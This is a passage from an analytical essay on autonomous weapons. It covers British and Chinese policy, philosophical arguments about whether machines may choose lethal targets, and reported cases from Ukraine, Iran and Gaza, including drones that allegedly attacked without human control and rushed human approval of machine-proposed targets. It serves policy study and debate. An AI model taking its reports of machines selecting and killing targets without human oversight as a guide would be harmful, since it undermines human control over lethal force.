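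The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A supplier's judgment that a model is unreliable is evidence, and the department could require the supplier's assessment as part of a weapon's testing without giving the supplier a veto. Whether a reliable model should choose targets is a policy question, and contracts are poorly suited to settling it because their terms are usually secret, differ between suppliers and lapse when the buyer changes supplier.

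### Britain and China

Britain's published policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), is in practice about as permissive as the American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it sounds stricter. The Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It explains that this can mean either real-time supervision or control through limits that people set on the system beforehand. A patrol aircraft that attacked fast boats by itself, within an area and time set by an officer, might therefore comply.

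British forces have also used a much narrower definition of autonomy. Doctrine published in 2017 reserved the word for a system that could understand its commander's higher-level intent. By that definition, the armed patrol aircraft would be merely automated, even if it chose and attacked boats. A government using such a definition can truthfully deny having autonomous weapons while owning some that the United States would call autonomous. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a definition it could use in practice.

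According to reports, Britain may drop its requirement for human involvement in targeting. The reports do not change the 2022 policy, and the significance of dropping the requirement would depend on what replaced it. Limits set in advance can already satisfy the requirement, so Britain could let a weapon fire without approval and still keep the requirement. Dropping it would remove the obligation to show that a person had set suitable limits.

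China, which is outside NATO, draws the line elsewhere. Its 2022 paper for the UN talks lists five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons: they are lethal, act without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, an armed patrol aircraft that chose every target itself would still be allowed as long as its operators could recall it. The paper is a diplomatic position, and China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09 that would show who must approve such an aircraft or what its operators may let it do.

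## Deciding whether a machine may choose and attack a target

In the provisional allocation for the strait patrol, a person decides whether to attack a vessel, but only because the example assumed a rule requiring it. Without that rule, the force would have to compare how well operators and software make the decision. Suppose a trial showed that both met the minimum standard, but that the software chose harmless boats as targets half as often as the operators did. Under the allocation procedure, the force would then assign the decision to the software, just as it might assign the software the job of recognising ferries.

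Many people would reject this result without disputing the figures. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. Error rates bear only on the empirical question. Peter Asaro is a philosopher of technology who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against these weapons.

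The procedure leaves some room for the moral question, because designers set aside any function that law or policy reserves for a person. But designers take the law and policy as given, and people disagree about what they should be for machines that choose and attack targets. The procedure also requires a score, and no score exists for whether stopping a minelayer was worth the danger to a fishing crew.

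There are five main answers: a person must decide; whichever performs better, person or machine, should decide; states should ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest; war will leave no choice but to let machines decide; or a person should decide with better advice from machines. Those who say a person must decide base separate arguments on law, responsibility and dignity.

### The law's judgments of context

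Asaro argues that a person must judge each particular attack to be legitimate before a machine may start using lethal force. He thinks this duty is implicit in the existing law of armed conflict, and that this law cannot be reduced to a program.

Distinction, for example, requires more than sorting combatants from civilians, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is intended to help one side against the other. If a fishing boat turns sharply towards a navy launch, the skipper is probably taking part in the fighting if he means to ram the launch for the enemy, but not if he is defending himself against an unlawful attack, and a patrol aircraft's camera would record the same turn in both cases.

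Proportionality is harder still. Asaro points out that lives and military objectives have no fixed values for a program to look up, and that people partly set those values when they make the judgment. In his view, the law imposes a duty to consider the human cost, which is different from a duty to produce the right answer.

He also requires that the person making the decision have time to deliberate, suitable training and enough information, and be accountable for it. The Patriot crew that approved the shot at the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute and very little information, so their approval would hardly meet his standard.

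Opponents reply that a commander can often make the judgment in advance. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, note that every enemy submarine, tank or fighter aircraft in a particular area may be a lawful target, and that existing AI can tell these from civilian objects. In that case, the commander who defines the area has considered the context, even if nobody considers each target. A person has therefore judged the attack if "attack" means the whole mission, but not if it means each strike.

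The law's drafters had human fighters in mind, but this also doesn't prove that they meant to forbid anything else, since they had no alternative to consider. And Asaro's technical claims are dated. He wrote that no known system could draw insight from contradictory legal perspectives, whereas language models now write plausible arguments for both sides of a case. But his conclusion doesn't depend on those claims, because he says that no level of performance would make a machine an acceptable replacement for a person. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American legal scholars who oppose a ban, say that people either accept this kind of principle or don't.

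### Someone to answer for each death

The argument from responsibility begins with a crime. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine has reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, but they do not justify the killing. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for trial in the pilot's place and rejects them all:

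- **The programmers.** They may have warned the buyer about the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
- **The commander.** Commanders answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, because they accept that risk when they fire. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish the commander for its choice.
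- **The machine.** He assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer, and doubts that a machine ever could. If one did, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would save nobody.

Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for every death. If no one is, he writes, we treat our enemies like vermin. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to bear the blame. He accepts that the weapons of 2007 were still similar enough to artillery for commanders to answer for them. His objection to autonomous weapons becomes stronger as machines become more autonomous.

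Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that the comparison with child soldiers actually supports holding people responsible for killings by autonomous weapons. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight, and nobody doubts that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, and Simpson and Müller see no reason to treat a machine differently. By this reasoning, a commander who releases an unreliable aircraft over a fishing fleet is at fault for releasing it.

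This works well for failures that someone could have foreseen. For other failures, Simpson and Müller accept that there may be deaths for which nobody is to blame. They compare a weapon to a bridge. If a bridge collapses under a permitted load, an engineer or inspector has probably failed, but perhaps nobody has if it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, because the money needed to make it stronger could do more good elsewhere. A standard for armed robots could similarly tolerate a small number of wrongful killings.

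That concedes a lot, because a family whose father died when a machine chose to attack his boat may not see his death as comparable to a flood. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, instead propose that a person of high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machine does. Punishing a volunteer would be less unfair, and the family would have someone to hold responsible. But Sparrow thinks relatives are also entitled to know why someone died, and a volunteer who didn't control the decision could not tell them.

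In his later article with Henschke, Sparrow expects the law to settle the matter by holding someone further up the chain of command responsible. Legislators can do this, but making someone legally responsible does not make that person deserve the blame.

### The dignity of the person attacked

Some opponents would object even if the machine never misidentified anyone and an officer was accountable for every shot. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life, and that its algorithms reduce people to data points. The ICRC sees an ethical dilemma in effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines, although it does not want to ban every autonomous weapon.

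The ICRC's blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) also quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, who called the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". His argument does not apply directly to war, because police officers may normally kill only in response to a threat from a particular person, while soldiers may attack enemy combatants simply because they are combatants.

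*Robots and Respect* (2016) replies to a later version of Sparrow's argument, in which he objects that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants. It calls the supposed difference between these weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory". If a torpedo hits a ship and kills a sailor, nobody has considered him as an individual either. Supporters of the dignity argument can answer that someone at least considered the ship. But the commander of an autonomous aircraft also considers what kinds of ship it may attack, so the difference is one of degree.

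Sparrow was consistent on this point in 2007, because he condemned anti-personnel mines for the same reason. But if human decisions led to more deaths among fishing crews than machine decisions did, someone who consistently puts dignity first would have to accept the extra deaths.

### Let the better performer decide

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who has done research for the US Army, contends that autonomous systems could eventually behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. Soldiers commit crimes out of revenge after heavy losses, or out of fear and frustration, and poor training and unclear orders make this worse. Engineers can build a machine without fear or anger. The machine also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire in doubtful cases, even if it may be destroyed.

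He proposes an "ethical governor". Programmers translate the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders into constraints, and the governor blocks any attack that it finds would violate them. The governor depends on the information it receives, so it may allow an attack on a fishing boat that the recognition software has labelled as a minelayer.

In a published debate, Arkin says he does not favour lethal autonomous weapons as such, but finds the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". He would limit the machines to high-intensity wars between states and to special missions, such as guarding a perimeter or countering snipers, in which they need to follow moral standards only for the situations their designers planned for.

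Simpson and Müller add a condition about fairness. A weapon could save lives overall while making some civilians less safe, and they do not think the total excuses this. They illustrate the point with 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 would be expected to die:

| Policy | Expected deaths | Is anyone worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut everyone's risk to 1 in 1 million | 20 | No |
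| Cut the risk of 19 million people to 1 in 19 million, but raise that of the other 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 + 10 = 11 | Yes, 1 million people |
| Remove the risk for 10 million people and cut that of the other 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 10 | No |

They object to the policy with 11 deaths, although it causes fewer deaths than the one with 20. An armed robot resembles the policy in the last row if it removes the danger to one side's soldiers and also reduces the danger to the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller would permit the robots only if those civilians' risk of unjust death is lower than it would be from an all-human force, and as low as technology allows.

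The requirement for the lowest feasible risk could rule out full autonomy. If having an operator review the machine's choices makes fishing crews even safer, it seems the force should keep the operator. Asaro similarly argues that software good enough to choose targets is good enough to advise a person. But keeping the operator may lead to more deaths, because in the pooled experiments on people working with AI, the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

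Asaro's simpler answer to the argument from fear is that remote control already takes soldiers out of danger. This relieves much of the pressure that leads to crimes, without letting a machine decide whom to attack. Remote control doesn't fix poor training or unclear orders, but it removes the main advantage that Arkin claims for autonomy.

*Crimes of Dispassion* questions whether a lack of emotion protects anyone. It argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets, and that moral restraint weakens as killing becomes an authorised routine. The ICRC says the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. These conflicts are good evidence of how armed forces use accurate weapons, though they reveal little about what a machine could do under ideal orders.

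Testing would provide only limited reassurance. Even if a month of ordinary traffic showed that the patrol's software would attack no more than one harmless vessel in 10,000, that rate could still mean attacking one every ten days. Traffic would also change in wartime, because skippers would switch off their transponders and flee from aircraft, and the enemy would imitate them.

### Whether existing law is enough

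Some people who would judge autonomous weapons by their performance see no need for a new treaty. The preface to *Autonomous Systems*, a collection by Williams and Scharre published by NATO's transformation command, states that neither the law of armed conflict nor human rights law prohibits delegating military functions to autonomous systems in general. It adds that one contributor shows how people make the relevant legal and ethical decisions at each stage of NATO's targeting process before anyone deploys a weapon.

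On this view, the law already forbids using a weapon among civilians if it cannot distinguish them from combatants, and banning weapons that can make that distinction would protect nobody. Countries that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances.

The ICRC agrees that existing law restricts these weapons but says it does not answer every question. For example, the law requires an attacker to take feasible precautions but does not specify how much a commander must know about what an autonomous weapon will hit. A legal review also depends on predicting how the weapon will behave, which Asaro considers a serious difficulty in complex and ambiguous situations. Each state reviews its own weapons, so two states could reach opposite conclusions about the same aircraft.

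### Ban some weapons and limit the rest

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. In a joint statement published in November (Human Rights Watch, 2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots likewise called for a treaty that prohibits some systems and regulates others.

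This approach draws on arguments from both sides. The ban on targeting people responds to the dignity argument and avoids the hardest cases of distinction. The limits let a commander judge an attack in advance, because fewer unexpected things can happen in a small area and a short time.

The effect of limits can be large. Suppose the patrol's software wrongly attacks one harmless vessel in 10,000, but the commander confines the aircraft to a tenth of the strait for half an hour instead of letting it attack anywhere all day. If traffic is evenly spread, it will meet about two vessels:

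- vessels met = 1,000 × (0.5 / 24) × 0.1 ≈ 2
- expected wrongful attacks per flight ≈ 2 / 10,000, or one in every 5,000 flights

The commander could also look at those two vessels before releasing the aircraft.

Asaro would still object, because a lawful military object often has people in it. A weapon that recognises tanks kills their crews without anyone deciding whether to kill those particular people. A rule that treats weapons aimed at people differently from weapons aimed at equipment therefore protects some people and not others, depending on whether they are inside the equipment. Supporters can reply that a tank is much easier to identify than a fighter in civilian clothes, so the rule prevents many mistakes even if it doesn't fully respect everyone's dignity.

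Every weapon sometimes behaves unexpectedly, so armed forces can ask how much unpredictability is too much. Simpson and Müller's idea of an agreed standard of reliability could provide a threshold, but states would have to decide where to set it.

Checking compliance would be difficult too. Asaro observes that such a ban is new to arms control because it concerns how someone decides to use a weapon rather than the weapon itself. An inspector can count the missiles on an aircraft, but confirming that its software will attack only within a certain area for half an hour requires access to the software and some assurance that nobody will change it the next day.

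### Machine-speed attacks, jammed links and rivals

People who support autonomy because they think it necessary may also want human control, but doubt that a force can safely insist on it. In 2015 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force. But he added that in an attack at machine speeds, "we want to have a machine that can protect us" (quoted in Galdorisi).

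Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement for human involvement in targeting. One defended the idea to the Financial Times by saying that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Semafor also reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off their operators.

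Sparrow, who opposes autonomous weapons, foresaw these pressures in 2007. He expected some decisions to be needed faster than people can react, enemies to attack the radio links, and every country to have a powerful incentive to follow the first that removed the operator.

Lack of time justifies automatic action only when a person could not decide soon enough, which usually means defence against an incoming attack. If a machine has tracked a group of boats for an hour, lack of time is no reason to let it choose which to attack.

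If a force controls its unmanned weapons by radio, an enemy who jams the links can disable them all at once. But if a machine starts choosing targets when its link fails, the enemy can decide when no person is in control. For example, an enemy might jam an armed aircraft's link just as a fishing fleet passes. The force could instead have the aircraft finish an attack on a boat that an operator had already chosen, and otherwise hold its fire. It would then lose some opportunities to attack, which could matter greatly in a war against a strong opponent.

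The belief that rivals will not wait is the hardest to answer, because one country cannot remove the pressure alone. O'Connell's *Banning Autonomous Weapons* describes two opposed views of security. One holds that a country needs the latest weapons and should reinterpret any legal or ethical norms that hold it back. The other holds that security depends first on respecting legal principles that nobody may reinterpret to suit themselves.

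Simpson and Müller cite the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines as evidence that states can give up a useful weapon. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and the example has become weaker since Simpson and Müller wrote, because five European countries that border Russia left the treaty in 2025 and 2026. The ICRC prefers the precedent of the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed to before they were widely used. Autonomous weapons are already spreading, so states would now have to give up weapons they already have.

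An arms race also brings the danger of escalation and of failures that cascade at machine speed, both of which *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists among the military and strategic concerns. Asaro compares this to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and helped drive the Dow Jones index down by about 1,000 points, or 9 per cent. A stock exchange can halt trading, but no common authority can stop the machines of two navies from firing at each other.

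### Keep the person and improve the advice

Galdorisi, a former US naval aviator, wants an operator to make every decision to fire, with much better help from the aircraft. Before each decision, the aircraft would present the arguments for and against firing. Its software would estimate the likelihood that it has found the intended target and show the basis for this, such as face, voice or pattern of behaviour. It would also estimate the danger to bystanders and compare the effects of attacking now with those of waiting.

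He applies the same idea to surveillance. A US Navy Triton drone flying from San Francisco to Tokyo for about 15 hours could send video only of the ships it meets. It could then mark a ship as routine if the ship is in a known shipping lane, has filed its journey plan and is broadcasting its identity. It could alert the operator if a ship turns abruptly out of the lane.

The advice still needs careful design. Galdorisi includes the presence of known family members among the evidence that the software has found the right person, but their presence also means that they are within range of the missile. A display that showed only a higher confidence score, and not the danger to the family, would encourage the operator to fire when the family's presence should make the operator hesitate.

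Sparrow and Henschke doubt that people will stay in charge. Scharre had used the centaur, with a human head on a horse's body, as an image of people directing machines. Sparrow and Henschke expect something closer to the minotaur, with a bull's head on a human body. They expect machines to choose the targets while people carry and load the weapons, because AI is advancing faster at thinking tasks than robots are at physical ones. Amazon's warehouses already work this way, with workers following software instructions on what to collect and where to find it.

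They argue that a software recommendation can in effect become an order without anyone changing the rules. If the software has more information than the soldier and is usually right, a soldier who overrules it puts others at risk, so eventually nobody does. They suspect this has already happened with Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships at close range, and with its land-based version, even though US doctrine requires a person to authorise each use of the land-based version.

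The reply is that people can resist this. Human officers can command the systems that direct soldiers, and Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that who seems to be in charge depends on how much of the organisation one looks at. Their forecast rests largely on civilian examples and people's known tendency to trust machines too much. The West Point cadets, by contrast, seldom changed their answers on anyone's advice, though they might do so more often after a year with software that is almost always right.

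A military force could learn which prediction fits its own operators from the trial before fielding, which includes deliberately wrong advice. If the operators almost never reject that advice, the machine is choosing the targets, regardless of what the written rule requires.

### Which disagreements facts could settle

One way to tell a factual disagreement from one of principle is to ask whether people would change their minds if the figures came out the other way. Simpson and Müller would have to, because they forbid robots that increase the risk to civilians. Asaro would not. Most of the disputes contain some of each:

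| Question | Facts that would help | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Do machines attack fewer civilians than people do? | Realistic trials and investigated records of attacks by both | Whether a better record entitles a machine to decide |
| Can a commander foresee what the weapon will attack? | Tests against opponents who adapt | How much uncertainty is acceptable |
| Does an operator's approval change the outcome? | Trials with wrong recommendations | Whether approval matters even if it changes nothing |
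| Is there time for a person to decide? | Speeds, detection ranges, link delays and numbers of targets | Whether to accept missions that leave no time |
| Would rivals respect a treaty? | The record of earlier treaties and what inspectors can check | How much risk to take for the sake of a rule |
| Who answers for a wrongful killing? | What the law provides and who controlled what | Whether that person deserves the blame |

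Better evidence could bring Arkin and the ICRC closer together, since both care about what happens to civilians. It would do little to resolve the dispute between Arkin and Asaro. Governments can agree on a rule without settling it, if people with different principles support the same rule in a particular case.

### The armed patrol: a missile and a boat

Suppose the armed patrol aircraft also carries small interceptors, and someone ashore fires a missile at it. The aircraft detects the missile 6 kilometres away, approaching at 600 metres a second, so it will arrive in 10 seconds. The satellite link and the operator's reaction take six of those seconds, which leaves four to judge the threat and destroy the missile.

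On another day, a fast boat with several people aboard heads at 20 metres a second for a tanker 10 kilometres away. It will arrive in 500 seconds, so after the same six-second delay the operator has more than eight minutes left.

| Position | May the aircraft destroy the missile by itself? | May it choose and attack the boat by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| A person must decide | Perhaps, as an exception | No |
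| The better performer decides | Yes, if it reliably tells missiles from crewed aircraft | Only if this reduces the risk to civilians |
| Ban some weapons, limit the rest | Yes, within set limits | No if it targets the people; otherwise only within strict limits |
| Necessity | Yes | Not while the link works and there is time |
| Keep the person, with better advice | Yes, under instructions that people set beforehand | No |

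All five positions can allow the aircraft to defend itself against the missile. Asaro himself lists anti-missile defences among the borderline cases that a treaty might exempt. The agreement depends on the target having nobody aboard, and the Patriot crew's mistake in 2003 shows how that assumption can be wrong. The force could reduce the danger by allowing automatic fire only at objects moving faster than 500 metres a second, about twice the speed of an airliner. The aircraft would then have no automatic defence against slower missiles, and a fast military jet could still exceed the limit.

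The positions differ on the boat because it has people in it and more of the judgment depends on what they intend. They may be attackers, smugglers fleeing from someone else or fishermen with an injured man aboard, and they may try to surrender. The proposed ban on targeting people does not clearly cover this case. Software that recognises a class of naval vessel targets an object, but software that picks out a small open boat by the number and behaviour of the men in it comes much closer to targeting people.

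The argument from necessity is stronger if 20 boats approach together, because one operator would have only about 25 seconds for each. Four operators sharing the work would have nearly 100 seconds for each. A force that keeps too few operators can therefore create the shortage of time that it later cites as its reason for removing them.

Jamming could cut the link before the operator had chosen a boat. If the aircraft then did not attack, the tanker would have to rely on its escorts or crew, and people might die who would have lived if the aircraft had attacked. Those who insist on a human decision have to accept that possibility.

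For now, even someone who would choose between the operator and the software by their performance has reason to let the operator decide about the boat. Before handing over that decision, the force would need evidence from wartime traffic that the software puts civilians at less risk than its operators do, and peacetime trials cannot supply it. The operator also has eight minutes to look at the boat, try to contact it and order a warning shot.

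## What recent wars show about human control of armed machines

Armed forces in Ukraine, Iran and Gaza have used software to find, propose or attack targets, and they have divided the work between people and machines in different ways. Under remote control, a person chooses the target and steers the weapon, sometimes with help from software at the end. With machine advice, software proposes a target and a person approves it. With machine selection, a person launches the weapon, which then picks its own target.

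Journalists often call all of these "AI weapons", so readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. Outlook India (2026) points out, for example, that a drone that resists jamming is not necessarily autonomous, since an operator may still have to select and approve its targets.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

Jamming often cuts the radio link just as a drone nears its target, so Russia and Ukraine both use software that locks on to an object the operator has already chosen and steers the drone into it. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, this was the only large-scale use of machine vision in attacks until the summer of 2026. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as still critical when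 Ukrainian forces decide to attack.

In this arrangement a person selects the target but cannot call off the attack. If the link fails 300 metres from a truck and the drone flies at 20 metres a second, nobody can intervene for the last 15 seconds, even if a civilian climbs into the truck. Gunners accept a similar risk, because an artillery shell can be in the air for more than 15 seconds.

A drone that chose a new target after losing its link would be a much bigger change. Semafor reports that drones in Ukraine can increasingly do this, but it cites no particular attack.

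Ukraine uses small interceptor drones against incoming Russian drones, and accounts differ on how much human control the interceptors require. The Cipher Brief writes that the Octopus interceptor doesn't need a person to approve each interception. Outlook India reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, the operator of a new generation of interceptors selects the target and gives the command, and the drone then does the rest. These accounts may describe different models or settings. In both, the intended targets are uncrewed.

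BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes remotely controlled machine guns, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid, that use AI to detect and track people. The guns have no automatic firing option because of concerns about friendly fire. The company says it could enable one but wants more experience first, so a change in settings could move the same gun from remote control to selecting its own targets.

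### The ten-drone test near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier with no person in the loop. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, who had supplied the technology. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom reported that the Ukrainian embassy had organised the press event where he spoke.

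By his account, a unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar sent out ten quadcopters. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever their software recognised in a set area. Nobody could see their video or stop them. Piloted drones that the unit later sent to check the area found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

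HuffPost Greece reports that Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test himself and that no recording shows the drones attacking, which weakens the claim. The unit inferred the attack from what it found afterwards. Something else could have killed the soldiers, since the front line is full of artillery and piloted drones.

The setting is uncertain too. The account places the test during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, but Russia was on the offensive around Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a local counter-attack.

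Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to. Government rules forbid full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, so confirming it would mean admitting that a unit had broken them. Kokhanovskyy said that the force never used the method more widely, and that the government was discussing with companies whether to relax the rules. He makes such drones, so he has a commercial interest in that discussion. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, from another unit, told New Scientist that his regiment always keeps an operator in the loop.

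Some headlines left out this uncertainty. Tyson (2026), in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, presents the attack as the first autonomous killing of humans. The article also quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If that is accurate, the only decision people made about who might die was where to draw the boundary of the search area. The law of armed conflict protects wounded and surrendering soldiers, and nothing in Kokhanovskyy's account suggests that the software could recognise them.

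There is better evidence that Ukraine has tested letting machines select objects as targets. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, told the New York Times about recent tests against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He had been in a position to know, and his statement is hard to reconcile with the official ban. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

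### The filling station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a filling station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had probably chosen its exact target by itself. Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators had reached that conclusion from several pieces of evidence, which are not equally strong:

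| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antenna for an operator | Nobody was steering them; they could still have been flying a fixed route |
| About six flew together and none transmitted | The same |
| Recovered drones held a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the chip company Nvidia | They could process images on board |
| The computer's memory held pictures of the terrain | They could navigate by sight |
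| Its code listed kinds of object to recognise and attack, including propane tanks | They were meant to choose the final target themselves |

The code is the most important evidence about whether the drone targeted autonomously. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna would not prove autonomous targeting, because a drone can follow a programmed route without one. The investigators could read the code only because the Russians had not encrypted it, and have not published it for others to examine.

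Nvidia confirmed that it made the modules in the New York Times's photographs. This doesn't show how the Russians used them, since students and start-ups buy the same modules for a few hundred dollars. The photographed modules came from two drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Russia has not confirmed that it used autonomous targeting.

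Earlier finds make the Ukrainian account more plausible. In Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, describes a drone of the same mass-produced model, the Molniya, that carried only a camera and a computer. He had previously seen this setup only in another Russian drone, the V2U. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May.

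The city has also spent money on the assumption that the drones choose their targets by sight. Its defenders have set plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. This suggests that local officials believe the findings, but it doesn't prove them.

According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings hold up, the strike is the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports her statement without that condition.

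Even if the findings hold up, the three people died because someone chose to attack a filling station where civilians buy fuel and the drone flew badly, not because software mistook them for soldiers. Operators had sent the drone to the station, but it failed to get round a building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The strike is therefore stronger evidence about the choice of target and the drone's flying than about how well machines tell civilians from combatants.

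It would still be machine selection, because people had specified a type of target and the drone identified which object matched. That fits the UN expert group's description of an autonomous weapon, as the group's chair explained it.

### The first day of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. No outside body has verified the number, and Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* calls it a claim.

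The best account of what the AI did comes from the command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, who told Bloomberg that it did the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. He would not name the tools. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the operations who said that forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform made by Palantir, with Anthropic's language model Claude installed on it. On this evidence, Iran is a case of machine advice with human approval. Nobody has shown that software selected and attacked a target there on its own.

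How much the software added is harder to judge. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't show how long anyone had to decide on each target. If 50 teams each handled 20 targets, each team had 72 minutes per target. The command has not said how many teams it used. It also had a long time to prepare. HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict* describes months of surveillance before the attack. It also acknowledges that the tools' precise function is classified, so its view that AI "likely contributed" to the tempo is an inference.

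The later figures fit a list that people had largely prepared in advance. In Israel National News' *CENTCOM commander*, Admiral Brad Cooper gives nearly 2,000 targets in just under 100 hours. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 13,000 after a month. The hourly rates are roughly:

- first 24 hours: 1,000 / 24 ≈ 42
- next 76 hours: 1,000 / 76 ≈ 13
- rest of a 30-day month: 11,000 / 620 ≈ 18

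The strike rate fell by two-thirds after the first day, which may mean that software wasn't producing new targets as fast as aircraft could strike them. But tired crews or munitions shortages could also explain the drop, so it doesn't prove that the software mattered little. Cooper described the opening as nearly double the scale of the 2003 attack on Iraq, when commanders had no comparable AI, but aircraft, weapons and sensors have also changed since then.

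A deadly strike on a school in Minab has become the main example of a possible failure. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's opinion that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. An outsider's opinion cannot establish whether software proposed the target, an analyst relied on old information, or both.

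### Gaza and the twenty-second check

The most detailed account of approval times comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

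The officers also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This estimates wrong labels, not deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list.

The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to Outlook India, the army says that analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. The two accounts conflict over what the software did, but in both, a person approved each attack.

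Abraham's sources had worked inside the process, and some described their own conduct unfavourably, which makes their accounts more credible. But they were anonymous, and the 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of a personal habit. The army has published no log that would show how common that habit was.

The same officer described handling dozens of names a day. Sixty names at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes, so the number of names alone does not explain the haste. The officer may have had other duties, or may have understood that superiors expected no more than a glance. A force that wants careful approvals therefore has to give officers enough time and make clear that it expects them to use it.

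### What an officer can check in 45 seconds

An officer who must approve or reject 80 proposed targets an hour, working without a pause, has an average of 45 seconds for each. Real systems could produce a similar queue. Ukraine's Avengers system can identify 12,000 items a week, or about 71 an hour around the clock, which would leave about 50 seconds for each if only one person were checking them.

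The officer would have to apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution in that time:

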